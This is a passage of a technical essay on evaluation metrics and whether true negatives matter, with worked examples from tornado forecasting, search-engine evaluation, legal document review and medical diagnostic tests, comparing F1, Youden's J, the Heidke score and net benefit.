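(Stephenson's table gives Finley a Heidke score of 0.365, but the counts give 0.355.)

Accuracy rises when the coin discards half of the useful warnings, while the other four measures fall. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed tornado and a false alarm, and 72 of Finley's 100 warnings were false alarms, so cancelling warnings raises it. Counting true negatives does not fully explain the rise, because two of the four measures that fall also count them.

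F1 and the Heidke score are close because chance explains few of Finley's successes. Random forecasts with the same totals would have got about 1.8 of the 100 warnings right on average, and Finley got 28 right. Subtracting 1.8 from TP turns the F1 of 0.371 into the Heidke score of 0.355, and Gilbert's ratio of 0.228 into 0.216. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, calls the corrected ratio the Gilbert skill score, but Stephenson uses that name for the uncorrected ratio. Published "Gilbert" scores are therefore not always comparable.

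### Why J is close to recall for rare events

Youden's J is the highest of Finley's four scores because the 72 false alarms barely lower it. The 2,680 correct rejections make the false positive rate only 0.026, so J is just below the recall of 0.549. Doswell and colleagues pointed out in 1990 that J approaches recall when correct forecasts of non-events dominate the data, as they do for severe storms. Stephenson treats this as a weakness of J.

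Eliminating all 72 false alarms would have raised J only from 0.523 to 0.549, but F1 from 0.371 to 0.709. J can also rise when a forecaster issues many extra warnings. If Finley had issued 500 more and correctly predicted ten more tornadoes, J would have risen to 0.541 and F1 would have dropped to 0.117, with only 38 of the 600 warnings correct.

J would rise here because the extra warnings bring 49 false alarms for each additional tornado found, and J rises whenever that number is below 54. Accepting that many false alarms could be sensible if they do little harm and warnings save many lives. But 54 is just the ratio of quiet forecasts to tornadoes in the data, and has nothing to do with the harm a false alarm does. F1 has the opposite problem at Finley's score, since it rises only if each extra tornado found brings fewer than 4.4 false alarms. With a measure that includes TN, someone still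 has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra tornado found.

Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, note that other traditional measures also tend towards trivial values as events become rarer. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, had proposed a measure that avoids this, but Ferro and Stephenson found that it depends on prevalence and that forecasters can easily manipulate it.

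Whether true negatives can be ignored also depends on which class we call positive. If Finley's event were "no tornado", the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado would be true positives and F1 would be 0.983. The 28 correctly forecast tornadoes would be the true negatives that F1 leaves out. Accuracy, the Heidke score and J would not change. F1 is therefore useful only if the choice of positive class reflects what people care about, as it clearly does when "tornado" is the positive class.

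### Can a score without TN show skill?

Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that J is the only measure in the forecasting literature suitable for rare and severe events such as tornadoes and avalanches. They make two objections to F1 that do not depend on how harmful each type of error is.

First, F1 alone does not show whether a forecaster did better than chance. The F1 expected from random forecasts depends on all four counts, including true negatives, so the same score can be better than chance in one case and worse in another. The following two sets of forecasts show this.

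| TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | TP expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 0.60 | 49 | −0.33 |
| 42 | 28 | 28 | 902 | 0.60 | 4.9 | 0.57 |

With only two true negatives, the forecaster did worse than someone who issued the same number of warnings at random, but the same hits and errors show considerable skill when there are 902 true negatives.

The objection is correct, but answering it rarely requires an exact count of true negatives. Ebert and Milne show that a forecaster beats chance when TP × TN is greater than FP × FN, so TN only needs to be larger than FP × FN / TP. That threshold is about 19 in the table and 59 for Finley's forecasts, which had 2,680 true negatives. For phrases in a document or boxes in an image, even a very low estimate of TN would usually be enough. Beating chance also shows little skill when events are rare. Random forecasts with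 Finley's totals, for example, have an F1 of only 0.024.

Ebert and Milne's other objection concerns direction of fit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Ebert and Milne compare a forecaster to the detective, because forecasts should match the weather. Recall and the false positive rate take the actual weather as the standard, since they divide by the numbers of tornadoes and quiet periods respectively. Precision divides by the number of forecasts, which in their view treats the forecast as the standard for the weather. They consider it absurd for a forecaster to claim that more tornadoes would have improved the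 score.

A forecaster's F1 can rise without any improvement in the forecasting, just because tornadoes become more common. If tornadoes had been twice as common and Finley's recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, his F1 would have risen from 0.371 to 0.490. J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, would have stayed at 0.523. This is a good reason not to use F1 to compare forecasters from different seasons or regions.

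The argument is much weaker when two forecasters forecast the same weather. The number of tornadoes is fixed at 51, so F1 is 2TP / (TP + FP + 51). Only the forecasts can change TP and FP, and F1 reaches 1 only if every forecast is correct. People who hear a warning also have good reason to care about precision, because they want to know how likely a tornado is. Ebert and Milne distinguish a forecast's quality from its value to users, and their argument concerns only quality.

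When two annotators are compared and neither one's labels are the truth, the choice of which to treat as the reference is also no reason to reject F1, because F1 is the same either way. J would be a worse choice because it depends on which set of labels is the reference. Stephenson found that swapping Finley's forecasts with the observations lowers J from 0.52 to 0.27, while F1 stays the same.

Ebert and Milne's third requirement, which applies only to severe events, is that a measure should penalise misses more than false alarms. They compare two sets of forecasts with the same numbers of true positives and true negatives. Set A has five false alarms and one miss, while set B has one false alarm and five misses. J is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B, but the Heidke score is 0.619 for both, and F1 is also the same for both.

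This is an objection to weighting the errors equally, not to leaving out TN. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that F-beta with β above 1 gives more weight to misses, and the Heidke score fails their test although it includes TN. The example is also less fair than it looks, because A and B are not rival forecasts of the same weather. They have the same number of hits, but B has four more misses, so it must have faced four more events. J penalizes misses more because the event is rare, and Ebert and Milne accept that this weighting would become a disadvantage for severe events that are common.

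Their avalanche example shows that even the choice between measures that count TN affects real decisions. The forecasting method they discuss finds the past days most similar to today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. In Swiss data, where about 7% of days had avalanches, J was highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. In Scottish data, where about 20% of days had them, J was highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. In both countries, a forecaster who used J would therefore issue more warnings than one who used the Heidke score.

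### Jolliffe's defence of the Dice coefficient

Jolliffe (2016), in *The Dice co-efficient*, recommends that meteorologists use F1, which ecologists call the Dice coefficient. Jolliffe argues that leaving out correct rejections (true negatives) is sometimes desirable, either because they are hard to define or because there are so many that they dominate most other measures. Meteorologists already use Gilbert's ratio in such cases. Jolliffe finds that the two measures share many good and bad properties, but considers the Dice coefficient easier to interpret, for instance as the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

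Ebert and Milne reply that if the number of true negatives is unknown or undefined, it may be impossible to tell whether a forecaster beat chance. If the number is known to be huge, beating chance is trivial. They conclude that measures such as F1 are useful only when the number of true negatives is unknown or not well defined, and that this is unusual in forecasts of rare and severe events.

Someone who cannot count the possible phrases in a document still knows that there are thousands of them, so it is wrong to treat an unknown number as if it could be anything, as the reply does. The previous calculations show that this rough knowledge is enough to establish skill and to estimate kappa closely. Jolliffe's two circumstances often occur together, and F1 is then a good substitute for a chance-corrected measure.

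Even in weather forecasting, TN is partly a matter of convention. Suppose Finley had made another 2,803 forecasts for places where tornadoes never form, and had correctly predicted no tornado each time. Accuracy would have risen from 0.966 to 0.983, J from 0.523 to 0.536 and the Heidke score from 0.355 to 0.363, while F1 would have stayed at 0.371. Ebert and Milne describe a related problem, the "scope challenge". Forecasts for a larger area are less informative, but dividing the map into smaller areas makes the event rarer in each one.

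F1 still depends on such choices. If a forecaster splits a region in two and issues the same warning for both halves, a tornado that strikes only one half counts as a hit and a false alarm instead of a single hit, and F1 falls. Leaving out TN makes F1 insensitive only to additional negatives that the forecaster gets right.

Ebert and Milne's argument is better when the set of forecasts is well defined and the aim is to compare skill across places or seasons, but Jolliffe's is better when the negatives have no natural boundary. Neither argument settles how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed event, and neither F1 nor J has a parameter for that ratio.

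### When leaving out TN is justified

When we compare classifiers on the same test set, we can always leave out the number of true negatives without losing information. F1 is then a suitable choice if its trade-off between false positives and true positives is acceptable.

Interpreting a single score without the number of true negatives requires good reason to believe that TN is far larger than FP × FN / TP and that the share of items flagged is small compared with recall. If both conditions hold, few of the true positives are due to chance, and F1 is close to kappa. Checking them doesn't require an exact count, but knowing that there are many negatives is not enough. A classifier that flags half of one million negatives has 500,000 true negatives and may still be no better than a coin toss.

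Comparing scores from different datasets is justified only if the number of false positives per actual positive is what matters. Such a comparison is reasonable when each alarm takes up someone's time and rejected items take none, however many there are. It is not reasonable when the aim is to measure how well the classifier separates the classes.

The data must also contain positives. If a region has no tornadoes and none are forecast, every forecast is a true negative and F1 is undefined (0/0). If there are any false alarms, F1 is 0, whether there is one or a thousand. If many regions, images or documents contain no positives, a measure of false alarms among the negatives has to accompany F1.

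A search engine that returns ten documents from a collection of billions easily satisfies the conditions about chance. A test for a rare disease may satisfy them too, but its negatives are patients, who need to know how often healthy people test positive. Particle physicists can count or estimate the background events they reject, so the reason for leaving these events out must be that they do not affect the result of the measurement.

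## Why does information retrieval leave true negatives out?

Irrelevant documents take up a search engine user's time only if they appear in the results. The user never sees the ones left out, however many there are. *Evaluation* quotes a 1968 paper by Cooper, who thought the main purpose of a retrieval system was to save its users the labour of reading and discarding irrelevant documents.

Suppose 50 of the 100,000 documents in a collection are relevant to a query, and the search engine returns 40 documents, 30 of them relevant. The collection then grows to a million documents, but none of the new ones is relevant. The table compares two possible outcomes. Fallout is the field's name for the false positive rate, so recall minus fallout is Youden's J.

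| Collection | Irrelevant documents returned | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall − fallout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 documents | 10 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.5999 |
| 1,000,000, no new ones returned | 10 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.6000 |
| 1,000,000, new ones returned at the old rate | 100 | 0.231 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.5999 |

If the engine returns none of the new documents, the searcher sees the same 40 results as before. If fallout instead stays the same, the searcher has to read 100 irrelevant documents, rather than 10, to find the same 30 relevant ones. F1 then halves, while recall minus fallout does not change.

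Correct rejections do matter when deciding whether to use a search engine. Cooper compared a search with reading the collection in random order. Finding S of the R relevant documents this way requires reading S × I / (R + 1) irrelevant ones on average, where I is the number of irrelevant documents in the collection. To find 30 relevant documents, a reader would go through about 58,800 irrelevant ones in the original collection and 588,000 in the larger one, compared with at most 100 in the search results. But any reasonable engine saves almost all of this work, so the saving does little to help choose between engines.

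### The Cranfield tests

Researchers knew early on that they could count rejected documents. The US National Bureau of Standards' *Evaluation of Information Systems* (1967) summarises a 1956 book by Perry, Kent and Berry that defined recall, precision (which it called the "pertinency factor") and an "elimination factor", the share of the collection that a system leaves out.

The tests that shaped the field took place at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared four ways of indexing 18,000 aeronautics papers. Each question came from a particular paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. The four systems succeeded in 74% to 82% of searches. Critics objected that the tests measured only recall, according to Robertson's *On the history of evaluation in IR* (2008).

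A follow-up test showed why precision was needed as well as recall. Cleverdon's team compared a Cranfield index with one from Western Reserve University on 1,300 documents about metallurgy. The Western Reserve index had 76% recall and 18% precision, while the Cranfield index had 70% recall and 34% precision. A Western Reserve user therefore read nearly five irrelevant documents for each relevant one, and a Cranfield user read about two.

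The second Cranfield project used a smaller collection of 1,400 documents and aimed to identify every relevant document for each of 221 questions. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) reports that students checked every document against every question, and the researchers who had written the questions then judged any additional candidates. Robertson notes that people argued about how complete the result was.

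With so few documents, the true negatives were easy to count. Of the 309,400 pairs of a question and a document, the judges considered 1,590 relevant and the other 307,810 irrelevant. *Factors Determining the Performance of Indexing Systems, Volume 2* (Cleverdon and Keen, 1966) tabulated fallout alongside recall and precision. Difficulty in counting true negatives therefore doesn't explain why information retrieval left them out. Yet precision and recall dominated from the start, and Sanderson finds that fallout is by far the least used of the three measures in published research.

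### The case for fallout

John Swets, the main advocate of fallout, came from signal detection, the study of how well people and instruments pick out signals from noise. In *Effectiveness of Information Retrieval Methods* (1967), he asks whether a system with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.40 is better than one with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.50. Precision and recall alone can't answer this, because the same system could produce both results by returning more or fewer documents. Swets wanted a measure of how well a system separates relevant from irrelevant documents, regardless of how many it returns.

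In Swets's model, a system gives every document a score, and the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, does not depend on the score threshold for retrieving a document. Swets also proposed the area under the ROC curve, a measure that does not require bell curves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen relevant document scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one.

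Swets applied the model to about fifty retrieval methods, and it fitted well. He also found that the distance depended less on the method than on the collection. In the Harvard experiments, for example, it varied by at most 0.55 between methods tested together on one collection, but ranged from 0.90 to 2.50 over all the collections. F1 would be a poor measure for such a comparison because it also changes with the share of relevant documents.

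Robert Fairthorne proposed recall minus fallout in 1964, under the name "discrimination". He argued that a search divides a collection into two parts, and that a measure of how well it does so should not depend on which part we label as wanted. He also pointed out that recall and precision are unsuitable when the aim is to establish that something does not exist, as when a patent examiner checks that nobody has already described an invention. If there are no relevant documents, recall is 0/0, so recall minus fallout is undefined too, although fallout can still be calculated.

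### Why the field kept precision

*Evaluation* replies that fallout is hard to justify for large systems. Nearly every document is irrelevant, so fallout is close to the number of irrelevant documents returned divided by the size of the collection. That size is the same for every system in a comparison, so fallout differs between them only because of the number of irrelevant documents returned, which precision already reflects. This holds when two systems have the same recall on the same query, because the one with lower fallout must also have higher precision.

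When recall differs, subtracting fallout from it causes a problem because the penalty for wasting the searcher's time with an irrelevant document shrinks as the collection grows. Don Swanson had earlier proposed recall minus p times the number of irrelevant documents returned, where p is a penalty the evaluator chooses. Recall minus fallout is the same measure with p set to one divided by the number of irrelevant documents in the collection.

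Suppose 100 documents in a collection of 10,000 are relevant to the query in Swets's example. The system with a recall of 0.70 returns 70 relevant and 70 irrelevant documents, and the one with a recall of 0.90 returns 90 relevant and 135 irrelevant. Switching to the second system adds 3.25 irrelevant documents for each extra relevant one. F1 falls from 0.583 to 0.554, while recall minus fallout rises from 0.693 to 0.886. Recall minus fallout would still rise if the switch added 98 irrelevant documents for each extra relevant one. In a collection ten times as large with the same 100 relevant documents, it would rise even at 998, although searchers wouldn't be ten times as willing to read irrelevant documents.

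The area under the curve has a similar weakness. In the second Cranfield collection, an average question had about 7 relevant documents and 1,393 irrelevant ones. A fallout of 0.10 means retrieving 139 irrelevant documents, so nine-tenths of the horizontal axis covers result lists longer than most people would read.

Fairthorne's analysis helps to explain why the field lost little by ignoring him. He paired discrimination with "distillation", which is precision minus the proportion of unreturned documents that are relevant. If both the relevant and the returned documents are a tiny part of the collection, discrimination is almost equal to recall, and distillation is almost equal to precision. In the original 100,000-document collection above, discrimination is 0.5999 and recall is 0.600, while distillation is 0.7498 and precision is 0.750. Using both of his measures would therefore have made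 little difference, but using discrimination alone would have meant ignoring precision.

Fallout remained in use for a time. In 1992, the US standards institute NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of large tests of search systems. An early results appendix from NIST includes recall at fixed levels of fallout and several measures based on precision.

### Why search engines are rarely scored with F1

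F1 does not depend on the order of the results, but most search engines rank them and most people read only the first few. Salton (1986) observed that users who have to choose between recall and precision mostly prefer searches that return few documents, because they then have less irrelevant material to examine.

The table uses two rankings from Sanderson. In the first, three relevant documents are at ranks 1, 3 and 5, and the search never returns two others. In the second, the only three relevant documents are at ranks 6, 9 and 10.

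| Measure | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| F1 at 10 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| R-precision | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The second ranking has the higher F1, although someone who reads only the first five results would find nothing useful. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. It suits a searcher who reads a fixed number of results, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how many relevant documents exist. However, a query with only three relevant documents cannot score above 0.30 at k = 10.

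R-precision avoids this limit by setting k to the number of relevant documents, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for each relevant document not returned, and averages the results. For the first ranking it is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5 + 0 + 0) / 5. Moving a relevant document up the list raises average precision, even if the set of results stays the same.

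Fixing k also means that counting true negatives can't change which engine does better on a given query. When two methods flag the same number of items, the one that finds more relevant items does better on every measure, including recall minus fallout. The measures can rank the engines differently only when averaged over several queries.

### Estimating recall when nobody has read everything

Recall, F1, R-precision and average precision all require the total number of relevant documents, and nobody can read millions of documents for every query. Swets described several ways to estimate this number without reading every document. One is to judge a random sample and extrapolate, as the consulting firm Arthur D. Little did with 400 documents out of 4,000. Another is to judge only a part of the collection that probably contains nearly all the relevant documents.

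TREC judged only part of the collection, which it chose by pooling. The organisers combined the top results from all the participating systems, had people judge them, and treated every other document as irrelevant. Powers points out that this penalised later, better systems, because a relevant document that none of the original systems had found counted as an error when a later system returned it.

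Suppose 100 documents are relevant but the pool contains only 80 of them. An old system that contributed to the pool returns 100 documents, 60 of them relevant. A new system also returns 100 documents, 70 of them relevant, but 15 of those 70 are outside the pool.

| System | True recall | Measured recall | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| New | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

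The old system's recall looks too high because the 20 relevant documents outside the pool are missing from the denominator. The new system loses 15 of its true positives, enough to reverse the ranking of the two systems. Pooling more documents from more varied systems reduces the bias.

Disagreement between judges seems to do less harm to rankings of search systems. Sanderson describes an experiment by Lesk and Salton, who collected two sets of judgements for 48 queries on 1,268 abstracts. The judges often disagreed, but three versions of a search engine ranked in the same order whichever judgements the experimenters used. This result supports using imperfect judgements to compare systems, but not to estimate a system's recall.

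### Document review in lawsuits

Lawyers often need to know the actual recall. In many lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, and reviewers use software to find them among perhaps a million emails and files. The other side wants to know how many relevant documents the software missed.

Suppose the software flags 50,000 of a million documents, and reviewers find that 40,000 of them are relevant. The reviewers then read a random sample of 2,000 of the 950,000 unflagged documents and find ten relevant ones. This share, 0.5%, is the elusion rate, the same quantity that Fairthorne subtracted from precision. It implies that the software missed about 4,750 relevant documents, so recall is about 40,000 / 44,750, or 0.89.

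The elusion rate is FN / (FN + TN), which includes the true negatives. The 1,990 irrelevant documents in the sample have no other use, but reviewers have to read them to estimate how rare the missed relevant documents are. The estimate is still rough because the sample contains only ten relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, which corresponds to a recall between 0.82 and 0.95.

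A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. If the software had flagged 6,000 documents, 5,000 of them relevant, the same elusion rate of 0.5% would mean 4,970 missed documents and a recall of only 0.50. Adding irrelevant documents also lowers elusion without improving the search. If the software correctly left nine million more documents unflagged, elusion would drop to 0.05% while recall stayed at 0.89. A sample of 2,000 would then contain only about one missed document, so checking recall would require a much larger sample.

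Language models can judge large samples cheaply, but small error rates matter a lot when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a model recognises 90% of relevant documents and wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant ones as relevant. In the original unflagged pile, it would correctly mark 0.45% of the documents as relevant and wrongly mark almost 1%. Treating these judgements as correct would give an elusion of 1.45% and a recall of 0.74 instead of 0.89, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

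If we knew the model's recall and false positive rate, we could correct the estimate by subtracting the false positive rate from the share marked relevant and dividing by recall minus the false positive rate. Here that gives (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.5%. But a small error in the false positive rate changes the result a lot, and assuming 1.2% instead of 1% would nearly halve it.

It is safer to have people check the documents that the model marks as relevant. In a sample of 20,000, the model would mark about 289, and people would confirm 90 of them. That gives an elusion rate of 0.45% and a recall of 0.90, slightly too high because the model missed ten relevant documents. To estimate how many it misses, people must also read some of the documents it rejected.

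## Why does medicine count true negatives?

A correct negative result can spare a healthy person a biopsy, an operation or months of worry, whereas leaving an irrelevant web page out of search results does nothing for the page. Healthy patients who test negative are also easy to count, because each one has a record and a test result.

The size of the gain depends on what doctors would do without the test. If surgeons would otherwise operate on all 10,000 people in the running example, the test prevents 8,550 needless operations but misses 100 people who needed one.

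### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Medical studies usually report a test's sensitivity and specificity separately from its predictive values. Sensitivity (recall) is calculated only from people who are ill, and specificity only from people who are healthy. A patient with a test result wants to know how likely the disease is given that result. After a positive result, that probability is the positive predictive value (precision). The negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN), is the share of people with a negative result who are healthy.

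Precision falls as positives become rarer, but the negative predictive value rises. The table shows both changes for a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Prevalence | Negative predictive value | Risk of disease after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

A hospital therefore cannot copy predictive values from a study with a different prevalence, but it can calculate its own from the published sensitivity and specificity. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues recommend a similar calculation for accuracy and net benefit in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, using a range of plausible local prevalences. These calculations are approximate because sensitivity and specificity also vary somewhat with prevalence.

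The true and false positive rates are relevant to the choice of treatment, although neither can settle it alone. In the model used by *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), treatment is the better option when the patient's probability of disease, given everything the doctor knows, is above a threshold that depends on the patient's welfare. Neither rate is such a probability, but together with prevalence they determine the predictive values, which are probabilities of this kind. The paper's claim that the rates are irrelevant to the choice is therefore too strong.

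### Net benefit

Suppose a doctor would recommend a biopsy to patients whose risk of cancer is at least 10%. Among patients at exactly that risk, ten biopsies find one cancer on average, and the other nine are needless. So the doctor considers finding one cancer worth nine needless biopsies. In general, if h is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, one true positive is worth (1 − h)/h false positives. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests finding this ratio by asking doctors the maximum number of patients they would biopsy to find one cancer.

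Net benefit uses the rate to put true and false positives on the same scale:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × h/(1 − h),

where N is the number of people tested. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* compares this to the profit of a wine importer who pays in euros and sells in dollars, and has to convert the costs before subtracting them. The result is in true positives per person. A net benefit of 0.20 is as good as finding 20 cancers per 100 people with no false alarms.

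The formula does not contain TN, but its weight h/(1 − h) does depend on the value of a true negative. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the weight from the values, or utilities, of all four outcomes. At a risk of exactly h, treating and not treating are equally good:

h × U(TP) + (1 − h) × U(FP) = h × U(FN) + (1 − h) × U(TN).

Rearranging gives

h/(1 − h) = (U(TN) − U(FP)) / (U(TP) − U(FN)).

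The numerator is what a healthy person loses by being treated, and the denominator is what an ill person gains. If the treatment becomes more dangerous, the numerator grows, so each false positive gets more weight.

The number of true negatives drops out because net benefit compares the test with treating nobody, in which case healthy people with negative results would have gone untreated anyway. The number reappears when the alternative is to treat everyone. The test's net benefit then exceeds that of treating everyone by

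TN/N × h/(1 − h) − FN/N.

*Decision curve analysis* gives an example with men who would all normally have a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer. At h = 10%, a prediction model has a net benefit of 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. Multiplying the difference by nine converts it from cancers found into biopsies avoided, and gives 9 per 100 men. This net figure equals the number of true negatives per 100 men minus nine for each missed cancer.

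Net benefit is also closely related to the predictive values. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses the link with positive predictive value to make net benefit easier to interpret. Algebraically,

net benefit = (share of people flagged) × (positive predictive value − h) / (1 − h).

A test is therefore better than treating nobody only if the people it flags have an average risk above h, and better than treating everyone only if the people it clears have an average risk below h.

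Like F1, net benefit is a single number, so two tests with different numbers of true and false positives can have the same score. It also depends on prevalence, which is the highest score a test can get. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls it unintuitive that a perfect classifier does not always score 1, but notes as an advantage that the value of each true positive and true negative stays the same when the class balance changes.

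### A sensitive test and a specific test

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, describe a choice between two tests for cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Patients who test positive have the nodes removed, which is relatively harmless, but if the test misses the spread, the cancer recurs. One test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, and the other has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20%, with h = 10%.

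| Policy | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 190 | 400 | 10 | 400 | 0.481 | 0.146 |
| Specific test | 100 | 40 | 100 | 760 | 0.588 | 0.096 |
| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The specific test has the higher F1, even though it misses half of the cancers that have spread, while the sensitive test has the higher net benefit. Switching from the specific test to the sensitive one finds 90 more cancers and causes 360 more needless operations, or four for each extra cancer. A doctor with an h of 10% would accept up to nine needless operations per extra cancer, but the switch would raise F1 above the specific test's 0.588 only if there were fewer than 2.4.

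F1 and net benefit weight false positives differently, but neither needs TN to rank tests on a fixed group of patients. Net benefit ranks them by TP − FP/9. If h were 20%, one true positive would be worth four false positives, and the two tests would have the same net benefit. Youden's J does include TN, but it is 0.45 for both tests and so doesn't favor either.

True negatives do matter for deciding whether to use the specific test at all. It correctly clears 760 patients but also clears 100 whose cancer has spread, so the cleared patients have an average risk of 11.6%. This is above the 10% at which the operation becomes worthwhile, so operating on everyone would be better than using the specific test. F1 gives the opposite ranking, with 0.588 for the test and 0.333 for operating on everyone.

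### Can a different beta solve the problem?

F-beta with β above 1 gives more weight to missed cases, but medical researchers rarely choose a β other than 1. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) report that a PubMed search found 13,531 records for "F1 score", 88 for "F2 score" and 2 for "F3 score".

The study describes four hypothetical tests for deciding who has a biopsy for a dangerous cancer. In the scenario, most doctors would recommend a biopsy once the risk reaches a threshold between 5% and 10%. The table uses h = 10%.

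| Test (sensitivity, specificity) | F1 at 20% prevalence | Net benefit at 20% | F1 at 12.5% | Net benefit at 12.5% | F1 at 9% | Net benefit at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific (0.60, 0.90) | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.522 | 0.065 | 0.460 | 0.044 |
| Sensitive (0.90, 0.60) | 0.514 | 0.144 | 0.383 | 0.074 | 0.303 | 0.041 |
| Highly sensitive (0.95, 0.50) | 0.481 | 0.146 | 0.349 | 0.070 | 0.271 | 0.035 |
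| Extremely sensitive (0.99, 0.47) | 0.482 | 0.151 | 0.347 | 0.072 | 0.269 | 0.036 |

F1 is highest for the specific test at all three prevalences. Net benefit is highest for the extremely sensitive test at 20%, the sensitive test at 12.5% and the specific test at 9%. (The text of the paper names the sensitive test as the best at 9%, but its table agrees with the figures here.)

Net benefit changes its ranking because the number of needless biopsies per extra cancer found rises above the limit of nine as prevalence falls. At 20% prevalence, replacing the sensitive test with the extremely sensitive one finds 180 more cancers per 10,000 patients and causes 1,040 more needless biopsies, or 5.8 per extra cancer. At 12.5%, it finds about 113 more cancers and causes about 1,138 more needless biopsies, or 10.1 per extra cancer.

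Assel and Vickers conclude that nobody can rationally choose β in advance, because small changes in prevalence can change the ranking. For example, F3 ranks the four tests correctly at 20% prevalence, but at 12.5% it ranks the extremely sensitive test above the sensitive one. With h = 5%, the extremely sensitive test has the highest net benefit at all three prevalences, but at 9% F3 scores the sensitive test slightly higher.

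The formulas confirm the conclusion for h = 10%. At 20% prevalence, F-beta ranks all four tests correctly only if β is above 2.37. At 9% prevalence, it puts the specific test first only if β is below 2.25, so no β satisfies both conditions.

The result is less damaging to F-beta if the aim is only to pick the best test. With h = 10%, F2 picks the same test as net benefit at all three prevalences, although it gets the full order right only at 9%. But nothing about a 10% threshold points to a β of 2 in advance. For F-beta to accept exactly nine false positives per extra true positive at the best test, β has to satisfy

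β² = recall/h − (number flagged)/(number of positives).

This gives a β of 2.6 at 20% prevalence, 2.3 at 12.5% and 2.1 at 9%. Calculating β requires both h and the test's results, which are enough to calculate net benefit directly.

Another problem, which no β can solve, is that F-beta cannot show that a test is worse than no test. Assel and Vickers give the example of a cancer with a prevalence of 0.1%, a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and doctors who would do at most 20 biopsies to find one cancer (h = 5%). Among 10,000 people, the test would find 8 of the 10 cancers and lead to 999 needless biopsies. Its net benefit is −0.0045, so it would be better to biopsy nobody. The test's F1 is only 0.016, but biopsying nobody has an F1 of 0. (The paper's own counts for this example do not match its stated prevalence, but its conclusion is correct.)

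Net benefit is a good measure only if the threshold h is well chosen. Assel and Vickers note that a young, healthy patient who worries about cancer may want a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient with other illnesses. Researchers therefore often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, in a graph called a decision curve. If one test is best over the whole range, they don't need to agree on a single threshold. In the scenario above at 12.5% prevalence, they would need to agree on one, because the extremely sensitive test is best at h = 5% and the sensitive test is best at h = 10%.

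### Proper measures and the ovarian tumour model

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Seventeen measures meet both of the paper's two criteria, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

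One criterion is that a measure should be proper, meaning that no set of wrong probabilities has a better expected score than the correct ones. A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and semi-proper if some wrong ones also get it. Net benefit is semi-proper because it depends only on whether each patient's probability is above or below the threshold h. If a measure is improper, developers can improve their score by making the probabilities less accurate.

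Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. The researchers tested it on 894 women, 434 with a malignant tumour. The model's probabilities were generally too low, so they also tested a recalibrated version. The table shows the results at the 10% threshold. The counts for the recalibrated version follow from its published sensitivity and specificity.

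| Version | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 414 | 164 | 20 | 296 | 0.818 | 0.443 |
| Recalibrated | 427 | 269 | 7 | 191 | 0.756 | 0.444 |

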